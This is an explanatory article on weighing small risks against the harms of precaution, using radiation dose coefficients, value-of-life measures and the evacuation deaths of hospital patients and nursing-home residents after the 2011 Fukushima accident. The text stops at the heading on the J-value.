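# Weighing small risks against the harm of avoiding them: cost-benefit analysis and proportionate regulation of low-probability hazards

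## How regulators put a number on a small risk

Cost-benefit analysis of a safety measure compares the harm that the measure prevents with the harm and expense that it causes. Governments apply it to road design, drinking water, factory chemicals and nuclear power. Regulation is proportionate when its strictness and cost match the size of the risk it removes. The comparison is difficult for small or improbable hazards because most of their victims can't be identified and appear only as a fraction of a percentage point added to a death rate. The people who lose homes, jobs or lives because of the precaution are often easier to identify. Regulators have worked out these calculations most fully for radiation.

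Suppose a reactor accident leaves fallout on a town of 1,000 people, and anyone who stays will receive 20 millisieverts (mSv) over the next year. A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose weighted for harm to the body. The authorities can move everybody out or leave them at home. American officials would face this choice at about this dose. Wisconsin Emergency Management's *Restricted Zone Guide for Emergency Managers* (2017) lists the US Environmental Protection Agency's triggers for relocation as 2 rem (20 mSv) in the first year, 0.5 rem in any later year, or 5 rem over fifty years.

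Two multiplications give the harm of staying:

- 1,000 people × 0.02 sieverts = 20 person-sieverts
- 20 person-sieverts × 0.05 deaths per person-sievert = 1 expected death

The 5% figure comes from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity whose recommendations underlie nearly all national radiation rules. In its 2007 general recommendations, Publication 103, the commission kept 5% per sievert as its overall coefficient for fatal risk.

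An expected death is an average over many such towns. If the coefficient is right, a single town has about a 37% chance of no radiation deaths, a 37% chance of one, and a 26% chance of two or more, and nobody would ever learn which had happened. A team led by Angela McLean estimated that if 100 people each briefly received 100 mSv, one would develop cancer from the radiation and 42 from other causes, AuntMinnieEurope reported in *Oxford review*. Scaled to the town, that is two radiation cancers, fatal or not, among some 420 others.

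### What the move costs in lives

Counting only deaths, the move is worth making if it kills fewer than one person in a thousand. In a rich country, roughly ten people in a thousand die in an ordinary year, so a move that raised the town's death rate by only a tenth for one year would cause as many deaths as it prevented.

*Nonradiological Health Consequences from Evacuation and Relocation* (Adams and Smith, 2021) pooled studies of people displaced by hurricanes, floods, fires, nuclear accidents and other emergencies. In the studies that covered mortality, the odds of dying were 1.76 times as high for displaced people as for people who stayed (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.09), and the excess was greatest in the first 60 to 90 days. But those studies mostly followed hospital patients and nursing-home residents, according to *Meta-Analysis on the Health Effects Resulting from Evacuation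 or Relocation* (Adams, MacMillan and colleagues, 2023), so the ratio is poor evidence about a healthy family with a car.

The odds ratio also needs a baseline before it yields a number of deaths. About 4% of the displaced people in the mortality studies died. Combined with the odds ratio, that implies that about 2.3% would have died without being displaced, a difference of 17 in 1,000. If 50 of the town's 1,000 residents were patients or nursing-home residents, which is a high share, moving them would cause about 0.9 expected deaths. That figure ranges from 0.2 to 1.8 across the 4% estimate's confidence interval of 1% to 9%. The calculation is rough, since displacement may not have caused all the excess deaths and a well-equipped move would presumably kill fewer people. Still, the deaths from moving this twentieth of the population could offset most of the benefit of moving everyone.

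People who survive the move can be worse off too. Adams and Smith found that the odds of depression were 2.5 times as high among displaced people. Adams and colleagues reported post-traumatic stress disorder in 32% of displaced people and 15% of others. Evacuation still makes sense when a hazard kills at once, and Adams and colleagues call it a grave mistake to leave people in the path of a wildfire. The decision is harder for hazards like the town's, where staying gives each resident a one-in-a-thousand chance of a death that may be decades away.

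The calculation depends on what would have happened without the measure (the counterfactual). Relocating people averts only the dose they have yet to receive. If they leave after receiving half the year's dose, relocation averts 10 mSv per person and half an expected death, while the harm of displacement stays about the same.

### What a dose is, and what the 5% assumes

Absorbed dose is the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue, measured in grays (Gy). The same absorbed dose can do different amounts of damage depending on the type of radiation and the organ exposed. Effective dose, measured in sieverts (Sv), is the sum of the absorbed doses to the organs, weighted for both factors. The organ weights reflect how much each organ contributes to the total harm from cancer and heritable disease. From here on, "dose" means effective dose. One sievert is 1,000 millisieverts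 (mSv), and one rem, the older American unit, is 10 mSv.

The worldwide average dose from natural sources is about 3.0 mSv a year, according to *Australian experts contribute to global radiation report* (2026), a notice from Australia's radiation protection agency, ARPANSA, about a new United Nations assessment. The previous UN figure was 2.4 mSv, and the increase reflects better data and methods more than any rise in radiation. The town's 20 mSv is therefore a little under seven years of average background. Australians receive only about 1.7 mSv a year, so an Australian who moved to a place with average background would take about fifteen years to receive an extra 20 mSv.

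Radiation harms people in two ways, and regulators treat them differently. Large doses kill so many cells that a tissue stops working properly. These injuries, called tissue reactions or deterministic effects, appear only above a threshold dose, because smaller doses kill too few cells, and they get worse as the dose rises. ICRP judges that no tissue loses function to a clinically relevant degree at absorbed doses up to around 100 mGy, which for X-rays or gamma rays over the whole body corresponds to 100 mSv. Doses in the town are far too low to cause radiation sickness.

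Cancer is in the other group, stochastic effects, where dose affects the chance of the disease but not its severity. For these, ICRP uses the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that below about 100 mSv each extra unit of dose adds the same extra probability of cancer, down to zero dose. The commission calls the model scientifically plausible and prudent, and thinks evidence is unlikely to settle whether it is correct. The dispute over LNT is covered with the American rule on keeping doses low. British emergency advice also separates the two kinds of effect. In *Advice for Radiation Emergencies 2019*, PHE recommended that planners avoid tissue damage altogether and, for doses below the thresholds for such damage, aim for the greatest benefit.

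The coefficient is based largely on studies of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whose deaths researchers had followed from 1950 to 1997 by the time ICRP wrote. The survivors received most of their dose in an instant, and much of the information comes from doses well above 20 mSv. Cells seem to cope better with doses that are small or received slowly, so ICRP divides the risk by two, which it describes as a broad whole-number judgement. A committee of the US National Academies chose 1.5, which raises the town's expected deaths from one to 1.3.

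ICRP also publishes a coefficient of 5.5% per sievert for cancer, weighted for lethality and lost quality of life, and adds 0.2% for heritable disease, for a total of 5.7%. The differences between these figures matter little here, but it is important that they are all averages. ICRP averages over both sexes, several populations and all ages from 0 to 84, so one resident's risk may be well above or below one in a thousand. For adult workers, its cancer coefficient is 4.1%.

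LNT also justifies adding doses together. Collective dose, the sum of the doses that everyone in a group receives, predicts deaths only if a millisievert does the same expected harm whoever gets it and whatever they have already received. On that assumption, there is one expected death among 20,000 people who receive 1 mSv each, the same as among 1,000 people who receive 20 mSv each or 20 million who receive a thousandth of a millisievert each. ICRP says that analysts should not compute cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations, as in the last case, because the uncertainties are too large and other people quote the result without the caveats. The commission intended collective dose for comparing protective options. The town is close to that purpose (a small group, a dose several times background, two options), but the result is still a planning figure rather than a prediction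 that someone will die.

### Deaths, years and money

The simplest measure of the harm is the expected number of deaths, which counts every death equally, whether the victim is 8 or 88.

Loss of life expectancy is the average time by which a hazard shortens the lives of the people exposed to it. If a fatal radiation cancer shortens the victim's life by, say, 15 years, the town loses 15 years in total, or about five and a half days per resident. This is the same risk as the one expected death, though few people would find the two descriptions equally alarming.

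The third measure is money, and analysts usually convert risk into money using the value of a statistical life (VSL). The name is unfortunate, since the VSL is not the price of a particular person's life. Suppose a job carries an extra yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, and employers have to pay $1,000 a year more to fill it. Among 10,000 such workers, the extra pay totals $10 million a year and the extra risk causes one death a year on average. The VSL is therefore $10 million, the extra pay divided by the extra risk.

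Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) mostly from wages, by comparing pay across jobs with different fatal risks while adjusting for education, industry, region and other measurable factors. They also look at what people pay for safer cars and similar goods, or survey people about what they would pay for a small cut in risk. Each method has known weaknesses. Workers may misjudge their risks, people who take dangerous jobs may mind danger less than most, and survey answers often barely change when the risk reduction doubles. VSL also rises with income, so a rich country's figure would be too high for a poor one.

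If averting a death is worth $10 million, a round number somewhat below what American agencies now use, then averting the town's one expected death justifies spending up to $10 million, or $10,000 a resident. A family of four would have $40,000 to cover rent, lost wages, the closed shop and the journey, before counting any deaths caused by the move itself. Many analysts would allow less, because the cancer lies years ahead and they discount future benefits as they do future money. At 3% a year, a death averted twenty years from now is worth about $5.5 million today.

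When the victims are old, the choice of measure can reverse the answer. Suppose relocating a town would prevent one cancer death that would have taken 15 years of life, but would kill two nursing-home residents who each had two years to live. The move would cause one more death than it prevented, yet it would save 15 years of life and lose only four. Under an ordinary VSL, which assigns the same $10 million to each death, the town should stay. It should move if regulators instead use a fixed value per year of life or the J-value, a measure based on life expectancy and used mainly to judge relocation after Chernobyl and Fukushima.

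Choosing whether to count deaths or years of life lost is a value judgment. Counting years implies that an old person's death matters less, which many people reject, while counting deaths treats the loss of two years and the loss of fifty as equal. Adams and colleagues suggest using average reduction in lifespan, or quality-adjusted life years, to compare the harm from displacement with the harm from the disaster itself, though they note that any such measure has limits.

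Splitting the group by age can sometimes avoid the dispute. Most radiation cancers take many years to appear, so an 85-year-old who receives 20 mSv will probably die of something else first, and her risk is far below the average on which the 5% figure is based. She is also the resident most likely to die from the move. Counting either deaths or years of life therefore favours her staying, though both measures may favour moving a healthy child. A single figure for the whole town hides this difference, which is one reason ICRP asks planners to work out when, where and by whom doses are received before adding them together.

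### Countervailing risks

A death on the evacuation bus is an example of a countervailing risk: a new or increased risk that comes from the measure meant to reduce the first one. The idea is older than the term. Whipple, in *Redistributing Risk*, had already observed that safety regulation can pass a risk from one technology or group of people to another. The standard treatment is *Risk versus Risk* (1995), where Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by two questions: whether the new harm is of the same kind as the old, and whether it falls on the same people. Esty, in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of the book, sets out the four resulting types. Applied to the town they look like this:

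| | Falls on the same people | Falls on different people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of harm** | *Offset*: evacuees receive radiation at the place they flee to | *Transfer*: clean-up crews take a dose so that residents can avoid one |
| **Different kind of harm** | *Substitution*: a patient dies when the move interrupts treatment | *Transformation*: an evacuation bus kills a driver from another town |

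Each of these occurs in ordinary regulation. Fuel-economy rules make driving cheaper, so people drive more and use up some of the petrol they saved, which is an offset. Cutting the chlorine in tap water lowers a cancer risk but raises the risk of water-borne disease for the same drinkers. This substitution is likely to do more harm than good, according to the book's chapter on drinking water. Removing asbestos from a building can transfer exposure from its occupants to the workers who strip it out. Banning asbestos could also remove a good material for brake linings, and the resulting crashes would be a transformation.

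A countervailing risk reduces the benefit of a measure but only sometimes exceeds it. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, cites American figures showing that driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Both kinds saved more people than they killed, but the passenger-side airbags had a much worse record and transferred risk from adults to children. Wiener thinks three decades of risk regulation had almost certainly done more good than harm, and he warns that some claims of countervailing harm are exaggerated. For instance, the danger to a worker on an asbestos job counts only to the extent that it exceeds the danger of the job the worker would otherwise have had.

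Graham and Wiener argue that competent regulators overlook such a harm mainly because it often falls outside their remit, on people with no voice in the decision. An agency responsible for radiation doses may never see the figures for deaths in nursing homes. Some changes can reduce both harms at once, which Wiener calls "risk-superior", such as an airbag that protects adults without killing children. For the town, a few days indoors while the most intense fallout decays might do something similar.

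### Limits, duties and cost-benefit tests

Regulators turn these numbers into decisions through three kinds of rule, and the town could fare differently under each.

A **fixed limit** is a ceiling that applies whatever it costs to comply. ICRP recommends 1 mSv a year for members of the public, and for workers 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, with no single year above 50 mSv. These limits cover planned activities, such as the normal running of a power station, but not medical treatment or emergencies. The town's 20 mSv is twenty times the public limit but doesn't breach it, because the limit doesn't apply in an emergency. For emergencies, ICRP advises governments to choose a reference level, generally between 20 and 100 mSv, and not to plan to let people be exposed above it. This level is a planning benchmark, and ICRP stresses that it does not separate safe doses from dangerous ones.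 A government that treated a 20 mSv reference level as a strict limit would evacuate a town at 21 mSv but not one at 19 mSv, although the expected deaths differ by a tenth of one person.

A **duty to reduce risk below the limit** applies even after the limit has been met. ICRP's version, known as ALARA, is to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", taking economic and societal factors into account. In the town, this might mean hosing down roofs, replacing the soil in the school yard and restricting local food, for as long as the next step is still reasonable. ICRP declines to name a dose at which the effort should end, but says the best option is not necessarily the one with the lowest dose. How far the duty extends therefore depends largely on what counts as "reasonable", and regulators disagree about that. In 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to remove the ALARA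 requirement from its regulations and rely mainly on fixed limits.

Regulators use a **cost-benefit test** to judge whether a measure does more good than harm. ICRP calls this justification and applies it to protective measures as well as to sources of radiation, so an evacuation has to pass it too. ICRP requires only a positive net benefit and leaves the search for the best option to others. Some tests convert every item into money and others leave the weighing to judgement, but all of them require an estimate of the chance of harm. When nobody can supply one, a condition known as deep uncertainty, regulators have to use other decision rules.

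Most systems combine the three, because a total doesn't show how the risk is distributed. Twenty person-sieverts can be 1,000 people at 20 mSv or 100 people at 200 mSv. Both come to one expected death at 5% per sievert, but in the second case 100 people each face a one in a hundred risk and the other 900 face none. ICRP includes restrictions on individual doses in its balancing procedure to prevent risk from being concentrated on fewer people in this way, even where that would be cheaper.

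## Evacuating hospitals and nursing homes near Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station on Japan's north-east coast, and three of its reactors melted down. The authorities faced the same choice as in the imaginary town, but they had only hours to decide and did not know the radiation dose. The evacuation was hardest on hospital patients and nursing-home residents, many of whom died within weeks.

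### The evacuation orders

By 6:25 p.m. on 12 March, according to the Ministry of the Environment's *Designation of Areas under Evacuation Orders*, the government had ordered everyone within 20 km of the plant to leave. It had begun with a much smaller circle the evening before:

- 11 March, 9:23 p.m.: people within 3 km must leave, and people within 10 km must stay indoors.
- 12 March, morning: people within 10 km must leave. The Ministry of the Environment counted 51,207 residents in this area.
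- 12 March, 6:25 p.m.: people within 20 km must leave, after a hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 that afternoon.
- 15 March: people between 20 and 30 km must stay indoors. This order lasted for weeks, and the government then changed it to voluntary evacuation.
- 22 April: the government closes the 20 km zone, and gives people in some more distant places a month to leave if they are likely to receive more than 20 mSv in the first year.

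The evacuation orders displaced 146,520 people, according to NAIIC, the commission of inquiry that Japan's parliament appointed. Many had to move again each time the evacuation zone grew, and some unknowingly moved to places with high radiation.

The circular evacuation zones set in March were a precaution against possible further releases from the reactors. By April the government had measurements of the fallout, so it could define zones by dose instead of distance. It chose a threshold of 20 mSv a year because that is the bottom of ICRP's range for emergencies. Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015), in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation … Higher than the Radiation Risk?*, trace the number to ICRP's constraints on workers' doses, which drew mainly on levels of risk that the Royal Society had judged acceptable. On that account, the number didn't come from comparing the radiation risk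 with the harm of moving people.

### Futaba Hospital

Futaba Hospital stood 4.6 km from the plant and had about 340 patients. On 12 March the 209 who could walk left in five buses with doctors and nurses, and all of them survived the journey. The director, Ichiro Suzuki, soon sent the remaining staff away too because he expected soldiers to arrive at any minute for the other patients, according to the government investigation reported in Otsuki's *GOVERNMENT PROBE*. Suzuki stayed with about 130 patients, many of them bedridden, and helped look after 98 residents of an affiliated nursing home. They had no power or telephone, and the nights were close to freezing.

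Soldiers took two days to reach the hospital. The first unit sent couldn't find the emergency control centre and had no radio link to its headquarters. Four patients had died by the time another unit arrived on 14 March and collected the nursing-home residents and 34 patients. It drove them north to a health centre in Minamisoma, where officials sent it on to Iwaki, south of the plant, by a long inland route. The journey took about ten hours and ended at a high school. Fourteen people died on the way or soon after arriving. Nobody had told the soldiers that prefectural officials had already found places for 82 evacuees in four hospitals.

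The rest of the rescue went little better. According to Nakagawa's *Abandoned at Futaba Hospital* (2021), four groups had left the hospital by the afternoon of 15 March, but people were still inside. Rescuers had overlooked 35 patients in an annexe and came back for them on 16 March. No hospital staff travelled with the last groups. Court records suggest that some patients died of dehydration after their intravenous fluids stopped.

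Government investigators counted 19 patient deaths during the five days of the rescue. The hospital reported that 40 of its patients and 10 of the nursing home's residents had died by the end of March. NAIIC attributed 60 patient deaths that month to complications of evacuation, counting all the hospitals and nursing homes within 20 km of the plant.

*Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency* cites a group of patients who left hospitals in the affected area between 15 and 26 March 2011. None died in transit, but 48% were dead by the end of the year. Patients on intravenous feeding died at about six times the rate of the others. The patients were already very ill and there was no comparison group, so the 48% figure doesn't show how many deaths the move caused.

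### Why some nursing homes lost more residents than others

Better evidence comes from Minamisoma, a city north of the plant, where every nursing home lay between 20 and 30 km away. The government had told people there to stay indoors. All the homes were evacuated anyway within two weeks, because of fear of radiation and dwindling supplies of food, petrol and medicine.

Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues (2013), in *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, studied 715 people who had lived in one of five nursing homes, out of the city's eight, in the previous five years. Before the earthquake, residents died at a rate of about 15 per 100 person-years. Afterwards the rate was about 40, or 2.68 times as high (95% interval 2.04 to 3.49). The homes differed greatly, as this table shows. The hazard ratios compare the death rate after the earthquake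 with the rate before it, adjusting for age, sex and care needs.

| Home | Residents on 11 March | Later deaths | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Food and heating before leaving | Vehicles; government help | Care on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 23 | 2.88 (1.74–4.76) | Poor food, no heating | Poor; no | Poor |
| 2 | 50 | 12 | 2.40 (1.24–4.67) | Poor food, no heating | Poor; no | Poor |
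| 3 | 50 | 9 | 1.39 (0.69–2.81) | Good food, heating | Poor; no | Poor |
| 4 | 69 | 25 | 2.37 (1.49–3.76) | Good food, heating | Good; yes | Fair |
| 5 | 87 | 6 | 0.77 (0.34–1.76) | Good food, heating | Good; yes | Fair |

Homes 1, 2 and 3 moved their residents 300 km or more without government help, to places that weren't ready for them. Residents slept on thin mattresses on the floor, and medical supplies stopped for three days. Home 5, which had suitable vehicles, official support and its own medical service, moved its residents only once, and its death rate did not rise.

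Good organisation did not protect residents at every home. Home 4 had almost the same advantages as home 5, but its death rate still more than doubled. Its residents were frailer and in and out of hospital, whereas home 5 was a rehabilitation centre. Home 3's residents had a bad journey after a week in which they were warm and well fed, and the rise in their death rate was small enough to be chance. Five homes are too few to separate these explanations, and the ratings come from interviews with managers who already knew how many residents had died.

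Evacuation distance made no measurable difference to mortality. Mortality was 1.94 times as high after the first move as after later ones, though this may be partly because the people who survived the first move were hardier. *Long-term observation of mortality among inpatients evacuated from psychiatric hospitals in Fukushima* even links longer journeys to lower mortality, perhaps because staff sent the stronger patients farther.

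Since all five homes had moved, Nomura and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of moving from the effect of the disaster. Their follow-up could, because it included facilities that had not evacuated. *Post-nuclear disaster evacuation and survival amongst elderly people in Fukushima* (Nomura, Blangiardo and colleagues, 2016) tracked 1,215 residents of seven facilities, 20 to 40 km from the plant, until mid-2013. Living through the disaster raised mortality by 10%, which was not statistically significant. Evacuation raised it by 82% (hazard ratio 1.82, interval 1.22 to 2.70), and for the initial evacuation the ratio was 3.37 (1.66 to 6.81). *Public health after a nuclear disaster* (Leppold, Tanimoto and Tsubokura, 2016) gives 3.37 as the ratio for evacuees in general, but it applies only to the initial evacuation.

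### Counting the days of life lost

To compare these deaths with cancers that might appear decades later, Murakami and colleagues converted both into loss of life expectancy. They examined four scenarios for the 191 residents and 184 staff at three of the Minamisoma homes: the actual evacuation, which they dated to 22 March; an evacuation 90 days later, once receiving hospitals were ready; no evacuation, with a first-year dose of 20 mSv; and no evacuation, with a first-year dose of 100 mSv.

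For the actual evacuation, the researchers compared residents' survival before and after the disaster. Based on their fitted survival curves, about 21% of residents died in the 90 days after the disaster, compared with under 3% in an ordinary 90 days. In two homes in the nearby city of Soma that didn't evacuate, 90-day mortality rose from about 3% to 8%. The researchers calculated the radiation risk by estimating doses and applying cancer risks derived from the Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors.

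| Scenario | Residents' total loss (person-days) | Loss per resident | Staff's total loss (person-days) | Loss per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid evacuation: deaths after the move | 11,000 | 58 days | Not observed | – |
| Evacuation after 90 days: radiation only | 1.7 | 13 minutes | 26 | 3.4 hours |
| No evacuation, 20 mSv | 100 | 13 hours | 1,000 | 5.4 days |
| No evacuation, 100 mSv | 530 | 2.8 days | 5,300 | 29 days |

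Murakami and colleagues stress totals of 11,000 person-days of life lost to rapid evacuation, against 27, 1,100 and 5,800 lost to radiation in the other three scenarios. The radiation totals include staff, who bear about nine-tenths of the loss because they are younger. The contrast is much sharper for residents alone, who each lost about 20 times as much life to rapid evacuation as they would have to a dose of 100 mSv.

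The figures depend on assumptions that skew them in different directions. Judging by the Soma homes, about five of the 58 days would have been lost without any evacuation, which leaves 53 attributable to the move. The three homes are numbers 1, 2 and 4 in the table above. Murakami and colleagues chose them for their type, location and available data, but the two homes they left out had the smallest rises in mortality, so the 58-day figure describes homes where the evacuation went badly.

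However, the fitted curves reproduce the 58-day loss only if the residents who died were those with the least time left to live, in which case the average victim lost less than a year. If the victims were typical residents with several years ahead of them, the true loss would be several times larger. The calculation also leaves out the higher mortality that continued after 90 days.

The radiation figures for residents are probably too high, by about a factor of ten, because Murakami and colleagues used the life expectancy of the general population. The 90-day figure is based on the site's actual doses, roughly 0.4 mSv for residents and 0.6 mSv for staff, which nobody could have known in March. It also leaves out any deaths from the later move, which the researchers list as "unknown", and any from three months in a home short of drugs. The gap between 27 and 11,000 is therefore closer to an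 upper limit on what careful preparation could have saved than to an estimate of what it would have saved.

Scaling up the 100 mSv row gives the dose at which the loss from radiation would equal the loss from evacuation. For residents alone, that dose is about 2 Sv, where people fall ill from radiation directly and the cancer calculation no longer applies. It drops to roughly 190 mSv if staff are included, as they must be because residents can't shelter without carers. At 100 mSv, a 20-year-old woman on the staff would lose 49 days of life expectancy on average, nearly as much as a resident lost by being moved. A home could reduce the loss among staff by rotating them or relying on older volunteers.

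### Disaster-related deaths

Japan counts the indirect victims of the disaster separately. Fukushima Prefecture's *ふくしまの復興* defines a disaster-related death as one caused indirectly, such as by exhaustion or failing health in evacuation, rather than by a collapsing building, fire or the tsunami. The Reconstruction Agency's latest national count, *東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数* (2026), lists 3,810 such deaths through the end of 2025. Fukushima Prefecture had 2,350, of which 2,112 were of people over 65. Miyagi had 932 and Iwate 472, although the tsunami killed many more people in both than in Fukushima.

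Certification usually begins when a family applies to its municipality for condolence money. A panel, typically of doctors and lawyers, then decides whether the disaster caused the death. The count therefore leaves out people whose families never applied, and it depends on how strict each panel is. Jiji Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026) lists certification among the institutional problems that the disaster exposed.

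Comparing Fukushima Prefecture with the rest of Japan gives a rough estimate of how many of the 2,350 deaths were due to the nuclear accident. By March 2021 the prefecture had recorded 4,151 deaths, 2,320 of them disaster-related, so the earthquake and tsunami had killed about 1,830 people there directly. *Importance of individualized disaster preparedness for hospitalized or institutionalized patients* (Yoshida, Sawano and colleagues, 2021) gives the disaster's confirmed death toll as 15,899, which leaves about 14,000 direct deaths elsewhere. The rest of Japan had 1,460 disaster-related deaths, or about one for every ten direct ones. At that ratio Fukushima would have had about 190 disaster-related deaths.

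That leaves more than 2,100 deaths that the earthquake and tsunami don't readily explain. Where these deaths occurred also suggests another cause. Tanaka (2015) found that disaster-related death rates exceeded the rates of dead and missing in areas around the plant that coincided exactly with the evacuation zones. Tanaka suspects that the stress of long displacement caused the deaths, since most victims' radiation doses were too low to have harmed them.

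Still, the 2,100 deaths cannot all be attributed to the March evacuation. Direct deaths are a poor guide to how many people lost their homes, and panels in the evacuated towns may have been more willing to certify deaths. Most importantly, the total combines deaths from the emergency with deaths from the years-long relocation that followed, a separate decision that analysts have assessed using the J-value. The deaths most clearly due to the emergency itself are those of patients and nursing-home residents in the first weeks and months.

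### Was the evacuation a mistake?

In *A Philosophical Inquiry into the Confusion over the Radiation Exposure Problem*, Ichinose (2016) separates "damage due to radiation" from "damage caused by avoiding radiation" and argues that the second was far greater. He cites an estimate by the Stanford engineers Ten Hoeve and Jacobson that evacuation prevented 28 cancer deaths (range 3 to 245). More than 1,800 people in the prefecture had by then died of disaster-related causes. In *Health Impact Caused by a Nuclear Disaster*, Ochi, a hospital doctor in Soma, blames a "misguided evacuation plan" for preventable deaths.

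Ichinose goes too far when he says that deaths that have occurred can count infinitely more than deaths that may occur. Precautions can only prevent deaths that may occur, so on his view hardly any precaution would be worth a life. His case doesn't need the claim, since 1,800 is much larger than 245, but the 1,800 include deaths from the tsunami's aftermath and from years of displacement. He also notes that 94% of some 9,750 residents of three affected municipalities received 5 mSv or less in the first four months, but those doses were low partly because people had left.

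The main reply is that officials couldn't have known how the accident would end. Only one of the prefecture's 24 fixed radiation monitors was still working. Nobody could retrieve the data on the release that the computer system needed to forecast the spread of fallout. NAIIC concluded that the accidents at Units 2 and 3 could have been worse, and that damage to the spent fuel at Unit 4 could have spread contamination further. Murakami and colleagues accept this and say they don't mean to call the homes' decisions inappropriate.

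Suppose that a nursing-home resident had three years to live and that the feared release would have killed everyone who stayed. A rapid move that shortened the resident's life expectancy by 53 days was then worth making if the chance of such a release was above about 5%. The threshold was probably higher for a home 20 to 30 km away, since few releases would kill people indoors at that distance. A healthy family loses much less by leaving, so a far smaller chance would justify moving them. The uncertainty is therefore a good defence of the 20 km order for the general public, but a weaker one for moving the frailest people at the same speed.

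The threshold also depends on how well officials can expect the move to go. If every home could have moved its residents as home 5 did, even a small chance of disaster would have justified leaving. An official who knows that there are no ambulances, escorts or beds should demand a higher probability of disaster before ordering an evacuation.

The decision to leave Futaba Hospital was defensible because the hospital was less than 5 km from reactors that were exploding. Patients died because the staff were sent away with the fittest patients and nobody told the soldiers where the beds were. In Minamisoma, the government ordered people to stay indoors for weeks without making sure they had food and medicine, and the nursing homes decided to leave without being ordered to. The study of psychiatric inpatients cites evidence that mortality was also higher among patients who stayed in hospitals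 short of heating, food and staff.

Officials also made the opposite mistake of evacuating some people too slowly. Data released on 23 March showed high radiation in some places outside the 20 km zone, but the government took another month to move the people who lived there.

The uncertainty of March 2011 doesn't excuse officials' failure to prepare beforehand. The prefecture's disaster plan didn't cover a nuclear accident caused by an earthquake. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised the government, began revising its emergency guidelines in 2006 but held back, partly for fear of worrying residents whom officials had repeatedly told that nuclear power was safe. Also in 2006, according to Nomura and colleagues, 54 of the prefecture's 59 municipalities reported having evacuation strategies for elderly people.

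Japan's courts have considered only whether the accident could have been foreseen. Newsday reported that in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two executives of TEPCO, the plant's owner. Public prosecutors had dropped the case, but a civil prosecution panel then charged the executives with negligence over the deaths of 44 elderly patients during or after evacuation. The court held that the executives could not have foreseen a tsunami as large as the one that hit the plant. The court was not asked whether someone should have planned the evacuation better.

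### What changed in emergency guidance

In Publication 146 (2020), its advice on large nuclear accidents, ICRP warns that a hurried evacuation can itself kill hospital patients and frail elderly people, and it asks planners to prepare for these groups. In its 2007 general recommendations, ICRP said that a dose rising towards 100 mSv would almost always justify protective action. Murakami and colleagues' figures are consistent with that for the general public, but they suggest that protective action for nursing-home residents should often be something other than rapid evacuation.

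American guidance already made some allowance for this. The Environmental Protection Agency's protective action guides call for evacuation or sheltering when people would otherwise receive 10 to 50 mSv over four days. The 1992 version let planners shelter people who are hard to move at doses up to 50 mSv, and the 2017 revision kept the same range. But American planners lacked a measure of the harm evacuation causes, so the NRC sponsored the Adams and Smith review, published as NUREG/CR-7285, to supply one. The review doesn't require anyone to change an evacuation plan.

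*Death rates spike among elderly evacuees from Fukushima* reports that, soon after the accident, official Japanese committees proposed that vulnerable patients stay where they are until someone can move them safely. It adds that this requires emergency power and stocks of food, water and blankets. Under the present guidelines, people within about 5 km of a plant leave before any release, and those who need the most help start earlier. If moving them would be too dangerous, they can shelter in buildings fitted with filters. Between 5 and 30 km, people stay indoors at first and move only if measured radiation passes set levels. In 2025 a review team at the nuclear regulator recommended that people stay indoors for an initial three days, after which officials would consider supplies and decide whether sheltering could continue.

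General disaster law changed as well. Yoshida and colleagues report that municipalities must now list the people who would need help to evacuate and arrange alternative shelters. Homes for the elderly must have evacuation plans and hold drills. But as of 2021, there was still no specific strategy for keeping a hospital staffed, equipped and supplied with energy if it does not evacuate.

Staying put can also be the wrong choice. Yoshida and colleagues describe a nursing home in Kuma, in southern Japan, where 14 residents drowned in a flood in July 2020. The staff had held drills and followed their emergency plan, but they were short-handed, lacked information, and moved the residents too late.

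## Long-term relocation after Chernobyl and Fukushima

Once engineers have a damaged reactor under control and survey teams have mapped the fallout, the government has to decide whether evacuees should go home and whether others should leave for good. It can spend months on this decision and knows roughly what dose each village will receive, so uncertainty is a much weaker excuse here than it was for the rushed evacuations of March 2011, which it only partly excused. After both Chernobyl and Fukushima, governments kept large numbers of people away for years, and several later studies concluded that they kept away too many.

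### Who moved, and when

The Soviet authorities moved about 116,000 people in the months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. According to the University of Bristol's *Homes should not be abandoned after a big nuclear accident*, they began another relocation in 1990, which moved 220,000 more people out of contaminated parts of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine.

The Chernobyl Forum (2005), a group of United Nations agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, judged that most of the contaminated land was by then safe to live and work on, except for the exclusion zone around the plant and some other places. Radioactive decay, weather and clean-up had cut radiation levels several hundredfold. The forum projected that radiation might eventually cause up to several thousand fatal cancers among the clean-up workers, the evacuees and the residents of the worst districts,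 in addition to about 100,000 cancer deaths from other causes in those groups.

Counts of Fukushima evacuees depend on whom they include. NAIIC counts 146,520 people under evacuation orders, while studies of relocation often use 160,000. The University of Bristol counts 111,000 people moved by the government, of whom about 85,000 had not returned four and a half years later. According to *Appraisal of the Measures to Avert Health Risks* (Oka, 2020), the government lifted its orders for most of the evacuated municipalities between April 2014 and April 2017, except where the dose had been 50 mSv a year or more.

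Some evacuees do not return after an evacuation order is lifted. Naraha, a town inside the 20 km zone, reopened in September 2015. Almost two years later, only 1,784 of its 7,215 registered residents had returned, and a quarter of the registered population said they never would. About 4,000 people were living there by June 2020.

### How the J-value works

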